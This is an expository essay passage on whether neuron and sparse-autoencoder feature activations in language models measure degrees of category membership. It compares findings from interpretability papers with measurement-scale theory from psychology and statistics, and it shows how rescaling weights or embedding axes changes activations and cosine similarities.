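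Published figures for the average cosine in GPT-2 vary a good deal. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measures vectors that a 12-layer version has already processed, and reports an average cosine between random words of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. For the initial embeddings of the smallest GPT-2, two informal measurements give averages of 0.225 and about 0.3.

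It is not clear whether the baseline is similar in GPT-2 XL. Lee and colleagues compared the same 20,000 tokens across the four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the cosines between pairs of tokens were highly correlated across sizes. A pair that is relatively close in one size therefore tends to be relatively close in another. But the correlation doesn't show whether the average cosine is similar, because adding 0.2 to every cosine in one model would leave the correlation unchanged.

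The baseline cosine can differ between model sizes. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) reports that the tokens of the sentence "Cambridge is a beautiful city" had cosines above 0.90 with one another in the output of the small and medium models, but were well spread out in the large and XL ones. This result is for the models' output, not their initial embeddings, but it is a reason not to assume that the small model's baseline holds for XL.

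The baseline could reverse the October study's conclusion. If it is about 0.25 in GPT-2 XL, an average of 0.38 means that neighbours in a neuron's ranking are more alike than random tokens, which would be evidence for a link between membership and similarity. A baseline of about 0.4 would provide no such evidence. The embeddings are public, so the baseline would be easy to calculate.

Random pairs would not be a sufficient comparison for the November result, because rare tokens and pieces of words may be more common near the top of the ranking. Such tokens may also have unusual embeddings. In Lee and colleagues' lists of nearest neighbours in GPT-2 medium, the fragment "mathemat" appears beside "acial", "ussed" and "oit", which have no obvious connection to it. If rare fragments tend to be close to one another, similarity could rise with activation for reasons unrelated to the neuron's category.

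To check this, a researcher could replace each token with a random one of similar frequency and the same kind, such as a fragment for a fragment, and recalculate the cosines. The original rise would be evidence about the neuron only if it were larger than the rise among the replacements.

Another comparison would isolate the effect of close activations by pairing each neuron's 100 tokens at random instead of with their neighbours. The group's later work on zones of activation is close to this comparison. In layer 0, the average cosine between all tokens in the same quarter of the ranking ranged from 0.35 to 0.39 across the four quarters, compared with 0.38 for neighbours. Tokens next to each other in the ranking thus seem hardly more alike than tokens up to 24 places apart, as expected from the geometry.

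### Comparing activation with a prototype

A test that matched the psychologists' question would compare each token's activation with its similarity to a prototype of the neuron's category. Both are single numbers for each token, so the test would not need pairs of neighbours.

Using a neuron's weight vector as the prototype would make the test circular, because among vectors of equal length, the neuron's activation almost has to rise with their cosine similarity to its weights. The weight vector may otherwise seem the obvious choice, since researchers can already relate a model's weights to its vocabulary. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) lists the tokens that match particular directions. One direction matches "welcomes", "pioneering" and "milestone", and its opposite matches "incompetence", "pointless" and "lame".

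A better prototype would be the average of some known members. A researcher could choose 50 of a neuron's top 100 tokens at random, average the neuron's input vectors for those tokens, and measure how similar every other token in the vocabulary is to this average. Leaving out the 50 ensures that no token is compared with itself. The test should extend beyond the top 100 tokens because their activations differ too little to show the full relationship between activation and similarity. The researcher should also first subtract the average across all tokens from each vector, so that a direction shared by all tokens does not inflate the similarities.

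Even this test needs a control, because a neuron with random weights would partly pass it. The vectors of the tokens that activate it most all point somewhat in the direction of its weights, so their average does too. If the tokens' vectors were spread evenly in 1,600 dimensions, a neuron with random weights would show a correlation of about 0.5 between activation and similarity to that average. The same correlation in a trained neuron would therefore mean little. The test should check whether trained neurons have clearly higher correlations than random ones given the same inputs.

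The researcher could then replace the average with the 50 tokens and add up each new token's similarities to them, as in Nosofsky's exemplar model. If a neuron's category consists of several separate clusters, their average may lie in the empty space between them, and the sum should predict activation better than the average does. If the average predicts activation just as well, a single prototype is enough to explain it without assuming sub-categories.

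## Whether a neuron's activation is a degree of membership

Comparing a neuron's activation with a token's similarity to a prototype or to other tokens tests a claim about categories only if activation measures how fully the token belongs to a category. This requires three assumptions: the neuron stands for a single category, a higher activation means fuller membership, and the tokens with the highest activations are the best members. The second assumption can fail even when the first or third holds. A neuron that stands for a single category might activate equally for all its members, and the tokens with the highest activations might be the best members even if the order of the tokens below them meant nothing.

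### Three features in two dimensions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input, so its activation can't be read as a degree of membership in a single category. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activation vectors.

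Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. A network kept only the two most important features when the features often occurred together, but it could keep more when each feature was rare, though with some interference between them.

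Three features are enough to show how this works. Suppose a network's vectors have only two numbers, and it gives three features directions 120 degrees apart:

dogs = (0.87, 0.5)

democracy = (−0.87, 0.5)

music = (0, −1)

A text's vector is the sum of the directions of its features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of the text's vector with the feature's direction and turns negative results into zero. A text about dogs alone gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both democracy and music, which the network turns into zero. All three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is present at a time. A text about dogs and democracy has the vector (0, 1), and each of its features comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the vector is (0, 0) and the network can't recover any of them.

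We can treat the second number in the vector as a neuron. It is 0.5 for a text about dogs and 0.5 for a text about democracy, so the neuron is polysemantic. It is 1 for a text about both and also for a text with dogs at double strength. A higher value therefore doesn't show that the text belongs more fully to either category.

Real networks have much more room, because a space of 1,600 dimensions contains a huge number of directions nearly at right angles. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed that a neuron can become polysemantic because of its random starting weights, even in a network with enough room for every feature.

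Polysemantic neurons seem to be common. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) examined 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. This fits the low scores of most descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons.

### Below the highest activations

The GPT-2 XL studies used only the 100 tokens that activated each neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a selection like this leaves out in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. They added up the sizes of the changes, whether the network did better or worse.

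| Images that activate the neuron most | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
| --- | --- |
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly have nearly eight times the effect of 100 average images, but they are so few that almost all of the neuron's effect comes from the other images.

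These shares alone are compatible with activation measuring membership, because a category's ordinary members usually outnumber its best ones. But the images that activate a neuron more weakly can belong to a different category. Oikarinen and Weng divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal parts and plotted which kinds of image fell into each. Neuron 140 responded mostly to birds, with different kinds of bird at different activation levels, which is compatible with graded membership. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Dog-like animals are not poor examples of snow or skiing, so this neuron's lower activations do not indicate weaker membership in that category.

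Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of the probabilities that the image contains each of up to ten concepts. If the weights were 4 for snow and 2 for dogs, an activation of 2 could come from a definite dog or a 50% chance of snow. In ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, about twice that of the best earlier method, but they left about 86% of the variation unexplained.

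### Bands of activation

A polysemantic neuron's activation could still be informative if each category had its own range of values. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report something like this in several language models. Their "neurons" are components of the hidden state, the running vector to which each layer adds, rather than the units with an activation function that Pichat's group studied. These components can be negative, so a value of zero doesn't mean a concept is absent.

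For each component, Haider and colleagues grouped the values by the text's label, such as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech in a set of news articles. The values for each label roughly followed a bell curve. The label's band runs from 2.5 standard deviations below the average to 2.5 above it, which covers nearly 99% of a bell curve.

In the model Llama-3.2-3B, component 1525 is associated mainly with Sci/Tech. Texts in the middle of its Sci/Tech band were about microprocessors and other chips. Texts at the upper edge were partly about business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi hotspots, and those at the lower edge touched on sport or world affairs. Component 2587 had a similar pattern for Business, with technology at the upper edge.

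If this is right, the best members are in the middle of the band, not at the top. Suppose World, Sci/Tech and Business texts are equally common, with average values of 0, 2 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A text with a value of 2 has a 79% chance of being about Sci/Tech. The chance falls to about 50% at a value of 3 and to 12% at 4.

The evidence for purer texts in the middle is thin, though. Haider and colleagues took ten texts from each point in a band and had another language model, Gemini Pro, name what they shared. They gave Gemini the possible labels and the texts' position in the band, which could have influenced its answers, and they show results for only two components.

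The bands also overlap a great deal in some models. In Llama, with texts labelled by emotion, the bands for 42% of pairs of labels overlapped by more than three quarters, and only 4% overlapped by less than a quarter. In BERT, an older language model, 86% of pairs of labels from a set of encyclopedia articles overlapped by less than a quarter. Haider and colleagues had trained BERT, but not Llama, to classify the texts, so some of BERT's separation may come from that training.

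In a 12-layer GPT-2, the bands overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. The first two layers of GPT-2 XL may therefore be a poor place to look for bands, and Pichat's group did find its clusters of meaning spread across almost the whole ranking.

The bands do have some causal significance. Haider and colleagues set half the components in one layer of GPT-2 to zero, but only when their values fell within the band for one news topic. Accuracy on that topic fell by 85 percentage points, almost as much as when they zeroed the same components for every text. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 6 points, compared with 16 when the components were zeroed for every text. The method was less selective in Llama, where accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points, compared with 66.

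### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now study features instead of single neurons. They find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to rebuild a model's vectors from a few active features at a time. Templeton and colleagues calculate the activation of feature i for a vector x as

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, and a constant vector c:

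x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activation, which pushes most features to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two parts. In the earlier example, an autoencoder could learn separate features for dogs, democracy and music even though the vectors have only two numbers.

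A feature's activation thus comes from the same kind of calculation as a neuron's, with weights that favour sparse activity. The sparsity penalty also makes activations too low. If a single feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1, the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the activation. This sum is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the feature gets an activation of 0.9 instead of 1.

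Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the vectors. In the smallest autoencoder, 82% of the features tested did not closely match any neuron in an earlier layer, meaning that no neuron's activations correlated with the feature's above 0.3. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

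Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared features with components of the hidden state. They scored how well each unit's activations separate a set of labels, from 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every label to 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The averages for the model Gemma-2-2B were:

| Labels | Hidden-state components | About 16,000 features | About 65,000 features |
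| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of name | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Features separate the labels better in every case, but many remain polysemantic. Fereidouni and colleagues also listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech. About 38% of the listed hidden-state components were common to all four parts of speech, compared with about 18% of the units listed from the 16,000 features. This count is crude, because a unit whose activation is always high would appear on all four lists without responding to any particular part of speech. The separation score may have the opposite bias, because it is 1 for any unit whose activations all come from one label, which could happen by chance if the unit activates very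 rarely.

More importantly, a feature can separate a category from everything else without ordering its members. A feature that activated at 5 for every bird and 0 for everything else would separate birds perfectly but have no degrees. Another might activate at 9 for robins and 5 for penguins, or the other way round, and get the same score. The comparison supports features as better candidates for single categories, but it doesn't show that their activations measure degree of membership.

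### What weak feature activations contain

Templeton and colleagues examined the order more directly for four features with simple interpretations. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature matched the feature's description. Texts that activated a feature strongly matched very well, and those that activated it more weakly matched less well. The texts that most strongly activated a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge almost all referred to the bridge, while those that activated it more weakly included references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

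Ranking inputs by how strongly they activate a Golden Gate Bridge feature doesn't rank them from good examples to poor ones, though it looks that way, because only one thing is the Golden Gate Bridge. Another landmark in San Francisco is related to the bridge but doesn't belong to the category at all. Similarly, a feature for transit infrastructure, such as trains and tunnels, activated weakly for instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. Through-holes are related to tunnels only by a distant analogy.

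*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives similar examples from a news classifier. One feature's strongest activations were all on text about nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones were on text about international conflict in general. Another feature activated most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on a space probe but also on the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. The autoencoder activates exactly eight features for every token, so some weak activations may occur only because no other feature matched the token better.

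In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested weak activations with an odd-one-out task. They divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength, then mixed four texts from one group with a text that didn't activate the feature. The researchers did the task themselves and found the odd text 65% of the time, and 78% when the other four came from the strongest groups. Guessing would give 20%. Weak activations are therefore harder to interpret but usually not random.

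In a second version, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different strength group, and the language model Llama 3.1 70B had to find it. If features were on or off and had one meaning each, the model should do no better than chance. Paulo and Belrose expected that if features came in degrees, distant groups would be easy to tell apart, whether the odd text was the weaker or the stronger one. Llama found a weak text among strong ones up to 51% of the time, but a strong text among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. They conclude that most features are not both on-or-off and limited to one meaning, but they see no clear evidence that features come in degrees.

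However, a category with a prototype could produce this asymmetry. A penguin stands out among four robins. Among a penguin, an ostrich, a hummingbird and an owl, a robin is probably the least odd, because it resembles each of the others more than they resemble one another. A judge would pick it as the odd one out less often than chance. Paulo and Belrose did not test this explanation, but the possibility makes their result less clear evidence against graded categories.

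An activation of zero is not a reliable sign of non-membership either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features with clear descriptions that did not activate for any of the new texts written to match them, though in three cases this may be because of how the texts began. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which the inputs are a cat and a dog, both pets. An autoencoder with one feature has the same activation, 1.22, for both. With two features, it learns one that combines "pet" and "cat", which has an activation of 1.41 for the cat and 0 for the dog. With three, it learns a "pet" feature that has an activation of 1 for both. The cat and the dog are equally pets in every case, so the differences come entirely from the size of the autoencoder.

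*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can each miss interpretable features that others learn. Two researchers using the same model and data could therefore measure membership in different categories.

### Membership, confidence or strength

An activation might measure at least three things. If the activation of a feature for rain measures degree of membership, it should be low for sleet, which is arguably only partly rain. If it measures confidence that rain is present, it should be low for "it may be pouring outside". If it measures how heavy the rain is, it should be low for drizzle, even though drizzle is certainly and fully rain.

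Interpreting activation as a feature's strength fits the usual theory of features as directions. In a 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah requires such representations to have "intensity as scaling", meaning that a more intense feature gives a longer vector in the same direction. The GPT-2 XL neurons that activated more for stronger repetition also seem to fit this interpretation, since a sequence repeated ten times is more repetitive than one repeated twice, but both are clearly cases of repetition.

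Weak activations match a feature's description less well, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is lower confidence. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) argues for a similar view of hidden-state components, in which the sign carries the content and the size carries the confidence. When the researchers set every component of the final hidden state to 1 or −1, keeping only its sign, four models retained 56% to 94% of their accuracy at including the next token among their top five guesses. Much of the prediction therefore doesn't need the sizes, but this result doesn't show that the sizes measure confidence. That would require checking whether larger values go with more reliable information.

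If a neuron's activation reflects confidence, a middling value is not a degree of membership, just as a person's being unsure whether 9,991 is prime does not make the number partly prime.

There is little direct evidence that a neuron's activation is a degree of membership. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) measured, for each category, how many active features an item such as "penguin" shared with the category name, "bird". They found almost no correlation between this overlap and human typicality ratings from the experiments of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. But they recorded only whether each feature was active, so a bird feature that was much stronger for robins than for penguins would have counted equally for both. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also uses only the presence or absence of features, on the grounds that researchers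 don't yet understand well what the size of an activation means.

Researchers could separate the three readings with sentences about drizzle, sleet and possible downpours. People would rate how far the weather in each sentence counts as rain, how certain the rain is, and how heavy it is. If the three ratings varied independently across the sentences, comparing them with the feature's activations would show which rating the activations followed. The answer may differ between features, since heaviness is an obvious dimension for rain but has no clear counterpart for furniture.

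## Measurement scales: which comparisons of ratings, activations and cosines mean anything

Suppose a neuron's activation does rise with a token's degree of membership. A token with an activation of 4 then belongs to the category more fully than one with an activation of 2, but not necessarily twice as fully. The difference in membership between activations of 2 and 4 also may not equal the difference between 4 and 6. Typicality ratings and cosines raise the same problem. Psychologists usually approach it by asking what type of scale the numbers form.

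### Stevens's four scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed when they issued their final report in 1940. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations.

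The committee's test case was a scale of loudness that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measuring is assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different types of scale:

| Scale | Example | Rescalings that lose nothing | What the numbers show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
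| Nominal | Football shirt numbers | Any that keeps different numbers different | Whether two things are the same |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keeps the order | Also which of two things has more |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Also whether two differences are equal |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also how many times larger one thing is than another |

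On this approach, a comparison is meaningful only if it stays true under every rescaling that leaves the thing measured unchanged. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the steps from 10 °C to 20 °C and from 20 °C to 30 °C are equal on both scales, at 18 degrees each in Fahrenheit.

The scale type depends on what one can do with the objects being measured. Hand (1996) illustrates this with rigid rods in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, and that is enough for an ordinal scale. Laying them end to end and finding a third rod that matches the pair gives meaning to adding their lengths. Degrees of category membership have no obvious equivalent to laying rods end to end.

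### Lord's football numbers

Many statisticians rejected the idea that scale type should limit the choice of statistics. Their favourite argument is a story Frederic Lord published in 1953, about a professor who sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician compares their average with the average of all the numbers in the machine and finds that such a large difference would hardly ever arise by chance.

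The professor objects that shirt numbers only identify players, so nobody may do arithmetic with them. *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, a reply to Lord, quotes the statistician's answer: "The numbers don't know that." The professor then draws many more samples from the machine, and almost none has an average as low as the first-year team's.

Averaging nominal numbers thus seems to have produced a useful conclusion. Some of Lord's readers inferred that statistical tests concern only how the numbers are distributed, whatever they measure. Others made practical objections, such as Velleman and Wilkinson's complaint in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that statistical software built around Stevens's types ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Robinson (1965) blamed much of the criticism on a lack of clarity in Stevens's position and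 restated that position using set theory.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, give what seems the best answer. The statistician draws a conclusion about the machine, not the players. They argue that the average measures, on an interval scale, how far the machine favours low or high numbers. The test would miss tampering that left the expected average unchanged, such as removing every number from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99.

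A set of numbers has no scale type until someone specifies which property it is meant to measure. A neuron's activation may measure what the neuron adds to the next vector on a ratio scale, but measure category membership only on an ordinal scale, or not at all.

Hand, following Joel Michell, traces much of the dispute to different theories of measurement. On the representational theory, numbers stand for relations among things, so conclusions shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. On the operational theory, the measuring procedure defines what it measures, and good predictions are enough to justify it. (Michell's third theory, the classical one, treats measurement as finding the size of a real quantity relative to a unit.) A researcher who only wants to predict people's similarity ratings can therefore use any formula that predicts them well. But to claim that tokens belong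 to a neuron's category to different degrees, the researcher needs numbers that represent those degrees.

### Averages of ratings

People who rate typicality from 1 to 7 put items in order, but nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. This can affect which category has the higher average. Suppose two items from one category score 1 and 5, and two from another score 2.5 and 3. The first category has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.75. Taking square roots keeps all four scores in the same order, but the averages become 1.62 and 1.66, so the second category is now higher. If the scores are only ordinal, neither result is more correct.

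Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists relied on were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, they shouldn't average values on them. But he saw little point in forbidding this, since the results were often fruitful and the size of the error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are.

Some comparisons of averages are safe even on an ordinal scale. If the share of scores above each point on the scale is at least as large in the first group as in the second, the first group's average will be at least as high after any rescaling that keeps the order. The example above fails this condition because the first category has both the highest and the lowest score. Rosch's best examples probably meet it when compared with poor ones, since nearly every rater gave the best examples the best possible score. Comparisons between items in the middle are doubtful, such as between an item that half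 the raters score 1 and half score 7 and one that everybody scores 4.

Hampton's threshold account also depends on more than the order of the ratings, because its formula uses the difference between an item's similarity and the threshold. If the ratings were spaced differently, a curve of another shape would predict the same "yes" rates. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence that acceptance rises with typicality than that the thresholds follow a bell curve.

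### Differences between differences

Comparing two differences can go wrong in the same way. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discusses a memory experiment in which people in two conditions recall something after 5 or 20 seconds. If recall falls from 90% to 80% in the first condition and from 60% to 45% in the second, the larger drop in the second (15 percentage points instead of 10) doesn't by itself show that people forget faster in that condition.

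But the percentages matter to psychologists as evidence of something else, such as the strength of a memory, and the relation between the two may not be a straight line. Suppose the probability of recall is

p = 1 − e^(−m)

where m is the strength of the memory. In the first condition, m falls from 2.30 to 1.61, a loss of 0.69. In the second it falls from 0.92 to 0.60, a loss of only 0.32. Measured by strength, people forget faster in the first condition. And if recall in the second condition had fallen all the way to 20%, the loss of strength would have been 0.69 in both, even though one group lost 10 percentage points and the other 40.

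Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. Loftus shows four relations between memory and recall that all fit the same data. Two preserve the interaction, one removes it and one reverses it. If researchers know only that recall rises with memory, they can trust only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes. For example, one condition might have better recall than another after 5 seconds but worse recall after 20. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) presents a test of whether a rescaling could remove an interaction.

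Rips's stories about changed creatures seem to pass this test. Participants judged the bird altered by toxic waste to be more typical of an insect, but less likely to be an insect, than the young creature that would grow into an insect-like form. The order of the creatures reverses between the two questions, so stretching either rating scale would not remove the result. The claim that the toxic waste changed typicality more than membership is less safe, because it compares distances on two scales whose steps may differ.

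The experiment with moffos and quipis avoids the problem altogether. The students chose between two categories, and the researchers counted the choices.

### Doubling a neuron's activations

Activations look more precise than ratings, but their size is partly arbitrary. Consider a neuron with the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its activation is

h = ReLU(w·x + b)

and it adds h × v to the vector that continues through the network, where v is the list of the neuron's outgoing weights. Now double w and b and halve v. For any positive number k, ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z), so the activation doubles to 2h. The neuron then adds 2h × v/2, which is the same as before.

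For example, the neuron with w = (2, −1) and b = 1 had an activation of 3 for the token x = (3, 4). Doubling the weights and bias to w = (4, −2) and b = 2 gives an activation of 12 − 8 + 2 = 6. If we also halve all its outgoing weights, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and the neuron still contributes 1.5 through that connection. The network gives the same output for every text, and training could have ended with either set of weights.

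An activation of 6 in one neuron and 3 in another therefore doesn't show that a token belongs more fully to the first neuron's category. Doubling one neuron's activations preserves the order of the tokens, the equality of differences, and ratios. The neuron adds twice as much to the next vector for a token with an activation of 6 as for one with an activation of 3, whichever weights the network has, so activation measures the neuron's contribution on a ratio scale. But the first token may not belong twice as fully to the category, because membership could level off as activation rises, as recall does in the example from memory research.

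For GPT-2 XL the argument is only approximate. Its function, GELU, is

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Hampton's formula. Doubling z also changes Φ(z), so the result does not exactly double. For z = 1, GELU gives 0.841. Doubling z and then halving the result gives 0.977, which is 16% higher. For z = 3 the two values are 2.996 and 3.000, which are almost the same. For z = −1 they are −0.159 and −0.023.

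The tied tokens in neuron 113, such as "Denmark" and "vanilla", had activations from 1.4 to 2.62. For single activations of those sizes, doubling the input and halving the output introduces an error of about 7% at the bottom of the range and 0.4% at the top. The bend in GELU near zero therefore gives activations a kind of unit, which ReLU activations lack. But this unit comes from the shape of the function, not the neuron's category, so it doesn't make degrees of membership comparable across neurons.

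The arbitrary unit also affects the number of ties, because Pichat and colleagues matched activations to two decimal places. Doubling all of a neuron's activations would break many of these ties without changing what the neuron does. Layer 1 may therefore have fewer ties than layer 0 only because its activations are more spread out.

### Stretching the axes of an embedding

This problem is more serious for cosines, because rescaling can change their order as well as their size. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for simple recommendation models, which predict users' choices from their past choices. These models give each user and each item a vector, and the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector is the user's predicted interest in that item.

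Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, showing which items each user chose. The model has two tables of trained numbers, A and B. The rows of XA are the users' vectors, the rows of B are the items' vectors, and the predictions are XABᵀ, where the T means that rows and columns change places. One common way to train such a model is to minimise

|X − XABᵀ|² + λ|ABᵀ|²

The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large numbers in ABᵀ. A and B occur only as the product ABᵀ. Now take any table D that stretches or shrinks each axis by its own factor, and let D⁻¹ undo it. Then

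(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

so AD and BD⁻¹ satisfy the training objective exactly as well as A and B. The predictions are identical, but the cosines between items depend on D.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. A user with the vector (2, 3) has dot products of 5 and −1 with them. If we shrink the items' second axis tenfold, to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and stretch the user's second axis tenfold, to (2, 30), the dot products are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the items rises to 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98.

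Adding a third item at (0, 1) shows that the order of cosines can change too. Before the rescaling, its cosine with the first item, (1, 1), is 0.71, so the first item is more similar to the third than to the second. After the rescaling, that cosine is 0.10, and the first item is far more similar to the second. Such cosines are not even an ordinal measure of similarity, because equally good versions of the same model can differ in which pairs they make most similar.

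Steck and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters and trained a model with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable rescalings produced very different patterns of cosines from the same data.

The problem depends on how the model is trained. If training penalises the users' vectors and the items' vectors separately, rescaling one set and adjusting the other to compensate changes the penalty, so the cosines have only one possible set of values. Steck and colleagues point out that these values are still not necessarily the best measure of similarity. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but have not proved this.

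The axes of GPT-2 XL's initial embeddings can't be rescaled quite this freely, because normalisation depends on the spread of the whole vector, so shrinking one axis would affect the others. But the axes can be rescaled freely just before the neurons. If one dimension's trained factor and the constant that the model then adds were multiplied by ten, and every neuron's weight on that dimension were divided by ten, all the activations would stay the same, but the cosines between the vectors that the neurons receive would change.

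This complicates Pichat and colleagues' otherwise sensible suggestion to measure similarity with the vectors that reach each layer. Researchers who follow this suggestion could calculate cosines after the model normalises the vectors but before it applies the trained factors.

Rotating the axes, unlike stretching them, leaves every cosine unchanged. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses this to break a cosine into contributions from each axis. For two vectors of length 1, each contribution is the product of their coordinates on that axis, and the cosine is the sum. For the words "ultraviolet" and "light", the sum is 0.485 on two sets of axes, one a rotation of the other. On the set chosen to be easy to interpret, a single axis contributes 0.296, and the words that score highest on it concern the spectrum. On the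 other set, many axes make small contributions. An answer to Goodman's question about the respect in which the words are alike therefore depends on the choice of axes.

### Uneven embedding spaces

Even when the axes are fixed, a few of them can dominate the cosine. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996, although their last three numbers run in opposite orders, because the first number is so much larger than the rest. A rank correlation replaces each number with its rank within its own vector, giving (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), and correlates the ranks. The result is 0.2, because the 100 now counts only as the largest number in each vector.

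*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 measures of similarity on vectors from 19 language models, using seven sets of sentence pairs that came with similarity scores or yes-or-no labels. It mainly tested how well each measure put the pairs in the same order as those scores and labels.

In ten models the vectors varied fairly evenly across dimensions, and no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, much of the variation was in a few dimensions, and the rank measure's correlation with the scores was on average 0.053 higher than cosine's. That is a substantial improvement, because cosine averaged only 0.324 in these models, compared with 0.602 in the other ten. The larger the share of variation in the single largest dimension, the more the best alternative tended to improve on cosine (rank correlation 0.86).

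To check the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions along which each model's vectors varied most. In the nine uneven models, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the best alternative's advantage shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. This is good evidence that the dominant directions were responsible, though removing them also removes any other information they carry.

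A small version of GPT-2 was the most extreme case. One of its 768 dimensions held 41% of the variation, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. These figures describe vectors for whole sentences after processing by the model, so GPT-2 XL's initial token embeddings may not be as uneven. The figures are still a reason to measure how uneven those embeddings are before relying on their cosines.

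The rank measure does not solve the problem in general, because it depends on the order of the numbers in a vector. Stretching one axis can change the measure, and so can a rotation, which would leave cosine unchanged. The argument for using it is operational in Hand's sense, since it predicts people's judgements better in some models.

Parupudi's results also show that the absolute size of a similarity score means little. Before any adjustment, the measures differed a good deal in how closely their values matched the scores and labels. These differences shrank about twentyfold after Parupudi fitted an order-preserving rescaling for each measure, so the measures had differed mostly in their units.

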